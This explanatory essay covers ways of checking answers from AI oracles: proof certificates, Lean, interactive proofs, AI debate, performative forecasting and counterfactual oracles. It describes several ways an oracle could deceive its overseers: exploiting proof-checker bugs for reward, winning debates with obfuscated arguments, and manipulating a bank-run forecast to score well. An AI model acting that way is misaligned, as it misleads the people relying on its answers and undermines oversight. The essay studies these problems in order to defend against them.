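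The same difficulty arises with the decidable question of whether a program stops within T steps. For any T, there is a program with a short proof that it does not stop in that time, yet an accurate, trusted oracle must answer "don't know" unless it works on the question for almost T steps. Giving probabilities does not help. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a randomized program that stops with at least 99% probability, yet an oracle whose stated probabilities are always within 0.25 of the true ones must abstain on it every time.

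All of these programs are built to defeat one particular oracle. Under the theorem, an accurate oracle could still answer every question that anyone really wants to ask, and the theorem gives no reason to doubt the answers it does give. But software that calls an AI system is now common, and a company might well ask that same system whether the software works.

Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI*, using problems that look like school arithmetic. In one, a patient needs a total dose of 1 from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ per second, and the doctor wants to finish as soon as possible. If a₁ is 1/10 and a₂ is 1/2, the doctor should use only the second treatment, for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any split of the dose between the treatments is correct.

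The difficulty is that a number can be described in many ways. "1/2" and "1 divided by 2" are easy, but a questioner could also supply a program that prints better and better approximations. If the approximations for the two rates agree to a thousand decimal places, the rates may be equal or may differ further on. An oracle that always answers must eventually choose. An adversary can write programs for the rates that run the oracle on the question, wait for its choice, and then make the other treatment slightly faster.

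The paradox is that an algorithm could get all these problems right if each came in only one wording, but an AI that accepts every wording and always answers will be wrong infinitely often, however much time and memory it has. With one wording per problem, the algorithm would store the wording of the one problem in which the rates are equal and, for every other problem, compute digits of the rates until they differed. In the treatment example, the AI's errors do little harm, since two treatments with almost equal rates take almost the same time. The answers are still wrong under the theorem because the recommended durations are far from the correct ones.

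Bastounis and colleagues show that an AI can avoid these errors if it is allowed to give up. It receives the question and a time limit of M minutes, and within that time it gives either a correct answer with a proof or "I don't know". It will find the answer once M is large enough if the rates differ, but will say "I don't know" for every M if they are equal. An AI that answers all the solvable cases correctly needs the time limit, because no algorithm can tell in advance which questions it would eventually answer. When such an oracle says "I don't know" after an hour, the questioner cannot generally tell whether two hours would have been enough.

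The paper also shows that an AI can correctly answer a problem with equal rates even when ZFC can't prove the answer correct. A proof would have to show that neither rate ever exceeds the other, which can be as hard as showing that a program never stops. The paper further shows that no checking program, even one that uses random choices, can detect the AI's errors with probability above one half on every input. Bastounis and colleagues take this to mean that an AI can't be "almost sure". That is too strong for ordinary use, because the theorem only rules out success on *every* input. A checker could still be right about 99% of the questions that people actually ask.

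It is also unclear how much the paradox matters for current language models. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that benchmarks should reward abstention, but does not apply it directly to these models, because they may not reason consistently in the sense it requires. The questions that Bastounis and colleagues construct to defeat an AI contain a copy of the AI's own code for arithmetic, so a user is unlikely to type one by accident.

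### Asking whether a program is safe

People who use AI to write software will often want to ask whether a program is safe to run. Rice's theorem (1953) shows that such questions are undecidable too, because it applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Never deleting a particular file is one such property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains the word *delete*, which a simple search can check.

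The proof that safety is undecidable is a one-step reduction from the halting problem. For any program M, we can write a second program that simulates M internally and deletes the file if M stops. The second program is safe exactly if M never stops, so an algorithm that could always tell whether programs are safe would also decide the halting problem.

As with halting, one of the two answers is easier to confirm. If the oracle says that a program is unsafe, it can name the step at which the program deletes the file, and the questioner can run the program in isolation and watch this happen. A "safe" answer needs a proof, and some safe programs have none. Other requirements are harder to check, such as the requirement that a program eventually answer every customer. Pérez-Acle shows that no procedure can confirm success for every program that meets this requirement, and none can confirm failure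 for every program that breaks it. A program that has answered a thousand customers may fail to answer the next, and a customer who is still waiting may get an answer tomorrow.

Pérez-Acle shows how to take any checker that never certifies an unsafe program and construct a safe program, about as long as the checker, that the checker can never certify. The program searches for evidence that the checker would accept as proof of the program's safety, and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. If the search succeeded, the checker would be certifying an unsafe program, so the search never succeeds and the program never performs the action.

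Such programs seem to be rare. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running them for only 8 steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, but 128 steps missed none. This is reassuring about programs that nobody designed to pass the test, but it is much weaker evidence about a program from the oracle, which could have placed the harmful step after the end of the test.

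Rice's theorem applies only to methods that must give a correct verdict on every program, so it does not prevent anyone from proving that a particular program is safe. Linux, for example, has a verifier that admits small extension programs only if it can prove them safe, and it rejects some harmless ones. An engineer can ask the oracle to write a program that the verifier will accept, instead of asking whether an arbitrary program is safe. The verifier checks only for behaviour that its designers thought to forbid, so the engineer must still judge whether that includes everything that could do harm.

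## Checking the answer: proofs and interactive tests

The Linux verifier examines the program itself, so an engineer who uses it does not need to know who wrote the program or why. Many other answers can be checked this way, but the oracle has to supply a certificate, which is extra information that lets the questioner confirm the answer by computation.

### Answers that carry their own check

The certificate for 42 took 65 years to find. In 1954 Miller and Woollett, using an early computer at Cambridge, began searching for ways to write each whole number up to 100 as a sum of three cubes. By 2019 only 42 was left, apart from the numbers that division by 9 rules out. That September Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found that

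(−80538738812075974)³ + 80435758145817515³ + 12602123297335631³ = 42.

Anyone can confirm this with six multiplications and two additions. A pocket calculator would round the largest cube, which has 51 digits, but one line of code in many programming languages can compute the exact sum. A reader can check the last digit by hand, since the cubes end in 4, 5 and 1, and −4 + 5 + 1 = 2. About one wrong triple in ten would also pass that test, so the full sum is still necessary.

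Booker and Sutherland (2020), in *On a question of Mordell*, explain how they found the numbers x, y and z whose cubes sum to 42. The sum x³ + y³ is always a multiple of x + y, so 42 − z³ must be one too. Their program therefore went through the possible sizes of x + y and, for each, tried only the values of z that met this condition. Even with this shortcut and several others, the searches for 42 and a handful of other numbers took several hundred core-years (a core-year is one processor core working for a year). About 500,000 home computers shared the work and finished in a few weeks.

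The equation would be true even if the search program had been full of errors. A failed search is much weaker evidence, because even a faultless one would rule out solutions only within the range searched. The same program found no solution for 114, and Booker and Sutherland are reluctant to claim outright that none exists even within that range, because home computers usually lack error-correcting memory. In a separate check on the number 3, they ran 155,579 jobs in Google's data centres and detected errors in five.

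### Why "no" is harder to confirm than "yes"

The same asymmetry appears in Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of true-or-false variables meets every condition on a list. Making both a and b true meets the conditions "a or b", "b or not a" and "a or not b", and anyone can confirm this by reading down the list. If we add "not a or not b", no setting works. With two variables there are four settings to try, but with 300 there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The oracle can still support a "yes" for 300 variables in a few lines, by listing their values.

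Satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of question families in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that is quick to check. Most computer scientists suspect that some "no" answers to satisfiability questions have no short certificate, but nobody has proved this.

A problem about Pythagorean triples shows how long a proof of "no" can get. A Pythagorean triple is three whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, in which the squares of the first two add up to the square of the third. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains a complete triple. *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) showed that this is possible for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

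They turned the problem into a satisfiability question by giving each number a variable, true for one group and false for the other. Each triple must have at least one true variable and at least one false one. A computer can check their division of the first 7,824 numbers in a second. To show that no valid division exists for the first 7,825, they split the problem into a million cases and had a program refute each one. This took 800 processor cores about two days and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes.

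No valid division can include 7,825, because every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one group and 625 and 7,800 in the other. Each pair forms a triple with 7,825, so 7,825 cannot go in either group. The long part of the proof is showing that *every* valid division places these four numbers this way.

No person could read the whole proof, and Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view. A program can check it in about 16,000 processor-hours. The file was too large to share, so Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte certificate from which anyone can rebuild the proof in about 13,000 processor-hours. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a second check, by a program whose makers had formally proved it correct. This check needed a more detailed proof of 389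 terabytes and took 2,608 days of processor time.

Both checks establish only that a list of conditions has no solution. Somebody still has to confirm that the list describes Pythagorean triples, which is manageable here because the program that generated the list is 19 lines long.

According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that one of its models had found an algorithm that solves a standard form of satisfiability in less than exponential time. Three specialists are coordinating the review, including two who hypothesized in 1999 that no such algorithm exists. If the result holds up, a record of the algorithm's run would be a shorter certificate for the hardest "no" answers than most experts thought possible, though it could still be far too long to use.

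### How a proof checker works

Heule's checker handles only satisfiability. Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker, can handle almost any mathematics once it is written in Lean's formal language. The user defines the terms, states the theorem and supplies a proof. A small central program, the kernel, then checks the proof, accepting each step only if it fits one of a fixed set of rules. One rule lets a proof conclude Q from the earlier lines "P" and "if P then Q". If the second line is "if R then Q" instead, the kernel rejects the step, however plausible it looks to a human reader.

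Other parts of Lean help people find proofs, and AI systems can write them too. The kernel must check every proof, so a proof's origin makes no difference. *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, written by a mathematician for Scientific American, describes a hypothetical proof that arrives by letter from a stranger in the Indian city of Erode. Checking it by hand could take hours, but if the stranger had written it in a suitable formal language, a computer could check the logic. The same applies to a proof from an oracle.

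When the kernel accepts a proof, the questioner still takes four things on trust.

1. *The formal statement says what the questioner meant.* Goldbach's conjecture requires two numbers that are prime *and* add up to a given even number. Suppose somebody writes instead that there are two numbers which, *if* they are prime, add up to it. The oracle can prove this at once by choosing 4 for one of them, because 4 is not prime and the condition never applies. Lean's conventions can also catch people out. Subtraction on the whole numbers from 0 upwards stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0.

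2. *The axioms are acceptable.* Lean lets users add axioms of their own, and an oracle could "prove" a theorem by adding it as an axiom. Lean can list every axiom that a proof uses, so the questioner should look at the list.

3. *The checker's code is correct.* For several years a component of Coq, another proof checker, could confuse two cases of a definition that had more than 256 of them, and this was enough to prove a contradiction. Its developers fixed the bug in the 2010s.

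4. *The hardware did what the code told it to do.* The five faulty jobs in Google's data centres show that this sometimes fails.

Verifying the proof again on another machine, with a checker written by different people, will catch most accidental errors caused by hardware faults or bugs in the checker. But if developers reward an oracle for every proof the checker accepts, it may learn to exploit a bug that an honest mathematician would never come across. For the same reason, the questioner should write the formal statement, or at least closely read the one the oracle writes.

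### Two proofs that did not match their descriptions

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. The release included a written paper and a Lean proof.

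Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. So the problem is probably solved, but the Lean proof is not evidence that the paper's argument is correct. Anyone who builds on the paper's method is relying on an argument that the computer did not check.

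A second case, in October, concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the theory exists mathematically, and a committee of five physicists kept the 1,147-page manuscript private while they examined it. When they released it, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit complained in *The Shepherds Release the Flock* that their assessments mainly checked whether the Lean version agreed with the claims in ordinary language. He also disputes the promoters' claim that the theorem settles half of the prize problem, an objection that would stand even if every line of the Lean proof were correct.

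Reading a formal statement is usually far less work than reading its proof, but the reader has to understand the definitions the statement uses. A schoolchild could understand those needed for Goldbach's conjecture, while experts disagree about whether the definitions for Yang–Mills theory capture the problem.

### Why a theory cannot prove its own soundness

A cautious questioner might ask the oracle to prove that the checker never accepts a false statement. Some program would have to check that proof too. If that program is the same checker, a serious bug could make it accept a bad proof of its own correctness.

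Even a checker with perfect code depends on its theory, meaning its axioms and rules. A theory is sound if everything it proves is true. Suppose a theory could prove, for every statement P, "if P has a proof in this theory, then P is true". Let P be 0 = 1. The theory can prove that 0 = 1 is false, so it could also prove that 0 = 1 has no proof in the theory. It would then have proved its own consistency, which no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can do, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

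Martin Löb proved a sharper result in 1955. A theory of this kind can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" only when it can already prove P, which makes the assurance unnecessary.

Mathematicians can sometimes prove one theory sound or consistent by working in a stronger one. Mario Carneiro did this for Lean's rules in *The Type Theory of Lean* (2019), using ZFC with additional axioms about very large infinite sets. A sceptic can then question the stronger theory, but few mathematicians worry about this, because a century of work with ZFC has revealed no contradiction. A questioner is much more likely to be misled by a badly stated theorem than by a contradiction in the stronger theory.

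### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* calls the publication the largest public display yet of an AI system's ability to do research mathematics. OpenAI had asked the model about 4,000 questions, and mathematicians then had to decide which answers to believe.

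The manuscripts form 372 groups of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most came from one fixed procedure and used, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Exceptions include a result about the Riemann zeta function, whose write-up a person edited for readability.

OpenAI has published 700 AI-produced mathematical manuscripts, and about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data and acknowledges that some results without Lean proofs could contain errors. It has promised to publish corrections as new versions and keep the old ones public.

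Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day. A sign error had invalidated the central argument of one, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions.

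Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts.

Three of the 722 manuscripts were withdrawn, about 0.4%, but this is not an estimate of the error rate, because nobody could have read most of them in a day. Sutherland, who helped find three cubes that sum to 42, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the results without Lean proofs, which make up more than half. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified.

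The writing makes the proofs harder to check by hand. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and told *Scientific American* that he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and could not understand it. The same mathematician asked ChatGPT about the release, and it called at least one of the prominent results a serious hallucination. That answer is weak evidence unless it comes with a specific error that a person could confirm.

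Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Willison (2026) had pointed out in August that OpenAI released ten results with Lean versions but did not say how many other problems it had spent money on without success. These failures don't affect whether a result with a Lean proof is true, but for other results they might help people estimate how often the model writes a convincing proof of something false.

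A proof that no program has checked can be hard to judge. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted ten research problems set by experts and wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. It later said that at least five attempts were probably correct, but reviewers rejected one it had been confident about, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*.

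Someone who wants to use one of the 722 results should therefore check whether it has a Lean proof. If it does, they should read the formal statement as well as the manuscript's summary. If it doesn't, they should find out which other manuscripts the result depends on, since one sign error invalidated three manuscripts.

### Testing an oracle with a secret coin toss

Some answers have no certificate short enough to use. The questioner may still be able to check them by asking further questions that the oracle could not reliably answer correctly if its original claim were false.

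The standard example uses graphs, which are sets of numbered dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are the same if renumbering the dots of one turns it into the other. If the oracle says that two large graphs are the same, it can give the renumbering as a certificate. Nobody knows of a short certificate that always exists when the graphs are different. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson devised a test for this case.

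1. The questioner tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The questioner renumbers its dots at random and shows the result to the oracle.
3. The oracle has to say which of the two graphs it came from.
4. The questioner repeats this with a new toss and a new renumbering each time, and rejects the oracle's claim after a single wrong reply.

If the graphs really are different, a capable oracle can always tell which one the questioner used. If they are the same, a randomly renumbered copy of one looks exactly like a randomly renumbered copy of the other. The oracle can then only guess, and it will be right half the time, however intelligent it is. The chance of 20 correct guesses in a row is

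(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

which is less than one in a million.

A selective liar could pass any number of questions with known answers, but it is very unlikely to pass these 20 rounds, because they test the claim that is in doubt. The questioner knows the right answer to each round because they tossed the coin, and they don't need to know whether the graphs are different.

The coin toss must stay secret, since an oracle that could see it would pass every round. The renumbering must also be thoroughly random. If the questioner swaps the numbers of only two dots each time, the oracle may recognise the original from the unchanged numbers.

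### How far interactive proofs reach

Tests of this kind are called interactive proofs, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. The questioner can use random numbers and has only a reasonable amount of computing time, while the oracle may have unlimited computing power. An honest oracle must be able to convince the questioner of a true claim with high probability, and no oracle may have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one. IP is the class of question families for which such a test exists.

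In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, proved that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of question families that a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex, on a board of any size. A full winning strategy may be far too long to write down, but a powerful enough oracle could still convince a questioner that one exists.

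PSPACE also includes the "no" answers to satisfiability questions. Lund and his colleagues' method turns logic into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not a" becomes 1 − a, "a and b" becomes ab, and "a or b" becomes a + b − ab. The resulting polynomial equals 1 for every setting of the variables that meets the conditions and 0 for every other setting. Its values over all settings therefore add up to the number of solutions, and the answer is "no" exactly when this total is 0.

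To see how the questioner checks a total without doing the whole sum, take the single condition "a or b". Three of the four settings meet it. An honest oracle claims a total of 3 and sends a polynomial in a alone, found by adding the cases b = 0 and b = 1:

a + (a + 1 − a) = a + 1.

The questioner checks that the values of this polynomial at a = 0 and a = 1 add up to 3, then picks a random number for a, say 5, and asks for a polynomial in b with a fixed at 5. The table shows this exchange with an honest oracle and with one that falsely claims a total of 4.

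| Step | Honest oracle, claims 3 | Lying oracle, claims 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First polynomial | a + 1 | 2a + 1 |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Its value at a = 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Second polynomial | 5 − 4b | 5 + b |
| Sum of its values at 0 and 1 | 6 | 11 |
| Its value at b = 7, another random choice | −23 | 12 |
| The questioner's own value of a + b − ab | −23 | −23 |

In each round the liar has to send a false polynomial, because the true one would not add up to the liar's earlier claim. The false polynomial can agree with the true one at only a few points. Here they agree only at 0, so the liar would have escaped detection if the questioner had picked 0. In practice the questioner chooses from an enormous range, and both sides work with remainders after division by a large prime to keep the numbers manageable.

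This exchange can be far shorter than a written proof. After Heule and colleagues simplified the Pythagorean problem for 7,825, it had 3,745 variables and 14,672 conditions with at most three variables each. By a rough calculation, the oracle would send a little over 20 megabytes, compared with almost 200 terabytes for the written proof. The questioner would have a negligible chance of accepting a false "no".

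Nobody can use the method for this problem, because the oracle could not work out its replies. Its first polynomial summarises about 2³⁷⁴⁴ settings, and there is no known way to add them up. Heule's program avoided this by ruling out whole groups of settings at a time. The theorem shows that an oracle with unlimited computing power could convince the questioner, but a real oracle has limited power and may be unable to pass the test even when it knows the right answer. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum designed interactive proofs in which the oracle does only moderately more work than answering the question takes, but these proofs save the questioner the most work when the computation divides well into parallel steps.

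The questioner also needs random numbers that the oracle cannot predict. In the graph test, these numbers must stay secret throughout. In the polynomial test, the questioner can reveal each number, but only after the oracle has sent the polynomial it will be used to check. If the oracle knew in advance that the number would be 5, it could send a false polynomial that gives the correct value at 5.

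Finally, the question must be exact enough to turn into a graph or a polynomial. Nobody knows how to do this for "Which of these research projects should be funded?"

### Programs that check other programs

The program checkers that Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan describe in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (1989) avoid the problem of replies that the oracle cannot compute. A checker tests a program's answer by asking the same program other questions of the same kind. It almost certainly approves the answer if the program is correct on every input, and almost certainly reports a fault if the answer is wrong. It does not have to determine whether the program is right about anything else.

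A program that says only whether two graphs are the "same" or "different" can also be checked. If it answers "different", the checker makes secret, randomly renumbered copies as before and asks whether each copy is the same as the first graph. The program should answer "same" for copies of the first graph and "different" for copies of the second. If the original answer was "same", the checker marks one dot in each graph and asks whether the marked graphs are still the same. By trying different dots, the checker can match them one at a time until it has a complete renumbering, which it then verifies directly. Both tests ask only whether two graphs are the same, so a program that can answer that question correctly can pass them.

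Blum and Kannan assume that the program always gives the same answer to the same input, whatever else anyone has asked it. An oracle that remembers the conversation might adapt its replies to the test. A questioner can come closer to meeting this assumption by starting a fresh copy of the oracle for each question.

Some of these checks take little enough computation for everyday use. Multiplying two tables of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers takes a billion multiplications by the schoolbook method. In the 1970s Rūsiņš Freivalds described a faster way to check the result. The checker multiplies the second table by a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies the first table by the column that results, and compares the answer with the claimed result times the original random column. Each check takes at most about three million multiplications and catches a wrong result at least half the time. Twenty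 checks, each with a new random column, reduce the chance of missing a wrong result to less than one in a million and take about 6% of the original work.

### Debate between two AI systems

Most practical questions are too vague for any of these tests. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a substitute in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. They hoped exposing a lie would be easier than defending one.

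For example, suppose one system claims a total for 1,024 receipts and the other disputes it. The first must then give a total for each half. If the original total is wrong, either the two new totals don't add up to it or at least one of them is also wrong. In the second case, the opponent points to a wrong one. After ten such steps they are arguing about a single receipt, which the judge can read. Irving and his colleagues showed that, with perfect debaters, a judge with limited computing time could settle any question in PSPACE this way.

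Debate requires the honest debater to find the error. Beth Barnes described in 2020 how a dishonest debater can prevent this with an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example using prime numbers. Suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes, and the dishonest debater claims that it is prime. It could divide the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claim that each range contains none. At least one of these claims is false, because some range must contain a factor. The opponent can use a fast test to show that the number is not prime, but to identify a false claim it would have to find a factor, which may be beyond any computer. The judge could run the fast test here, but an informal debate about medicine or policy may have no such test, leaving the judge with a long argument in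 which nobody can find the mistake.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues address this problem by changing the opponent's task. One system, the prover, breaks the problem into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability without having to say which one is false. The prover can then challenge one of the probabilities as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover cannot tell where the false claim is either, it has no reliable way to pick a probability that is badly wrong. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. One assumption is that the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities do not change the conclusion. An argument that needs a thousand claims to all be true can fail this condition, because small doubts about each claim add up to a large doubt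 about the conclusion.

Experiments with debate have given encouraging but limited results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate on comprehension questions about stories. Two language models with access to the story argued for different answers, while the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

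These judges had some certificates, because a program marked which quotations actually appeared in the story. Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate helped on questions of this kind, where the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. On tasks where the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results were mixed compared with letting the judge answer alone.

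Repetition may also do less to lower an error rate of 12% than to lower the one-in-two chance in the graph test. Each new coin toss halves a cheating oracle's chance of success, but a judge who found a false argument convincing the first time may well find it convincing again.

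## Asking about events that the answer can influence

A question is performative if its correct answer depends on which answer the oracle announces. Forecasts about people can be performative, because people read them and act on them. Checking a proof, however, does not affect whether the theorem is true, and 42 was a sum of three cubes before anyone found the cubes.

Suppose a newspaper asks an oracle how likely a bank is to suffer a run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money before it is gone. If the oracle announces a high probability, some readers will empty their accounts, which makes a run more likely. If it announces a low one, they will leave their money in the bank. Other forecasts prevent what they predict. If an oracle predicts long queues on the coast road, drivers take the inland road and the coast road stays clear.

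Economists and philosophers once argued about whether a public forecast could be correct if it influenced the event it predicted. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, credits Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, with showing in 1954 that it could. A graph shows why, with the announced probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. If small changes in the announcement cause only small changes in the result, the graph is an unbroken curve from the left edge to the right. It must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the announced and resulting probabilities are equal, so the answer is self-consistent.

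But the curve may meet the diagonal more than once. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which announcing a probability p of a bank run leads to a run with probability

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so all three answers are self-consistent. The newspaper wanted information about the bank, but the oracle's reply will help determine whether the bank survives.

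### How a score for accuracy can reward a bank run

Developers usually train forecasters with a proper scoring rule, a way of marking forecasts under which a forecaster expects the best mark by announcing what it believes. One such rule gives a penalty of (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it does not. If the event has probability q whatever the oracle announces, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

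The oracle cannot influence q(1 − q), so it does best by announcing p = q, which makes the first term zero. Every other announcement does worse, and a rule with this property is called strictly proper.

With a performative question, q depends on p, so the oracle can also reduce the second term. That term is smallest when the event is almost certain or almost impossible, so the oracle gains by making the event more predictable. The table shows this penalty for the bank.

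| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

An oracle gets the best score by announcing that a run is certain. The bank will then probably fail, although announcing a 10% chance would probably have saved it. The oracle can choose this answer without preferring that the bank fail, because a very likely run is easier to forecast than a doubtful one. The answer is also dishonest, since the oracle announces 100% when it expects a run with a probability of 94.6%.

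Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions on how people react, the best-scoring announcement is almost never self-consistent. They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen reactions. The straight-line distance between the announced and actual probabilities averaged 0.10, which they consider substantial.

A different scoring rule helps only a little. For questions with two outcomes, some rules can make the error as small as the questioner likes, provided the announcement has a limited effect on the outcome. But under these rules, the reward for accuracy varies enormously with the probability. A human expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every such effect.

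In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) constructs a simple class of scoring rules that discourages manipulation when the questioner can audit the forecaster for misreporting. If the forecaster is a financial institution, the auditor can subpoena its documents, but it is less clear what an auditor would request from an oracle.

Another way is to score each announcement against the reaction to the previous one, so that the oracle gains nothing by influencing the outcome. If the first announcement about the bank is 50%, the chance of a run becomes 47.6%. The oracle announces that next, and its announcements keep falling towards 10%. If the first announcement is 70%, they climb towards 90%. The announcements become honest and the oracle no longer chooses among the self-consistent answers, but the bank's survival depends on an arbitrary starting point.

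### What training on past events leaves open

Training the oracle only on historical data, where its forecasts could not have influenced anything, might not avoid these problems. Rubi and Johannes point out in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that such data do not settle which kind of prediction the oracle learns to make. It might learn to predict what will happen once people have read its answer, or what would happen if it gave no answer. These are the same in every training example, so both kinds of oracle get the same score. Their answers differ only later, when somebody asks a performative question and acts on the reply.

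An oracle that takes its own influence into account might still have learned either to report its estimates or to maximise its expected score. Suppose that announcing an 80% chance of an event would make its chance 80%, and announcing 30% would make it 30%. An oracle that maximises its score announces 80%, because the expected penalty under the rule above is 0.16, compared with 0.21 for announcing 30%. For an oracle that only reports its estimates, both answers are equally acceptable, so something else must determine which one it gives.

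Rubi and Johannes see some reason to expect honest reporting. An honest oracle and one that maximises its score both have to estimate the probabilities, but the second must also work out what to announce. This extra work gains nothing during training, so the simpler, honest policy has an advantage. However, no test on historical data could confirm that an oracle is honest, because both policies give the same answers there.

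The oracle might also have learned to maximise its total accuracy across all questions, including later ones. It could then distort today's answer to bring about a rapid stream of easy questions. Rubi and Johannes would like an oracle that ignores every effect of its predictions, but they do not know how to train one. They worry that an oracle that steers the world towards predictability could be very dangerous, because living people are hard to predict.

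Readers offer some protection, because they are unlikely to carry out a plan that the oracle predicts will end badly for them. This does not always work. If a trusted oracle predicts that share prices will fall, each shareholder does better by selling early, even though they would all be better off if nobody sold.

### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed a counterfactual oracle, which earns rewards only when nobody reads its answer.

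1. The questioner chooses a quantity F, such as a company's profit next year, and specifies how a machine will measure it.
2. The oracle produces an answer, o, which nobody has seen yet.
3. A random device decides whether to erase the answer. This happens rarely, say 1% of the time.
4. If there is no erasure, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Only then do people read the answer.
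5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where E is the erasure, I_E is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, and S is a proper scoring rule for quantities. A common choice is S(F, o) = −(F − o)², which penalises the square of the error.

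The oracle can affect its reward only in the 1% of cases with an erasure, so it should answer as if one will happen. Let m be the expectation (the probability-weighted average) of F when nobody reads the answer, and let v be its variance, a measure of how widely F spreads around m. The expected reward is then

0.01 × (−v − (m − o)²).

Since nobody reads the answer in these cases, the oracle cannot change m or v, and its best answer is o = m. Suppose the profit would be equally likely to be 4 or 8 if nobody read the forecast. Announcing 6 gives a penalty of 4 either way, while announcing 8 gives a penalty of 16 or 0, which averages 8. The erasure rate shrinks the expected reward but does not change which answer is best.

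Many other scoring rules would do as well. For any smooth curve g that bends upwards everywhere, Armstrong and O'Rourke use

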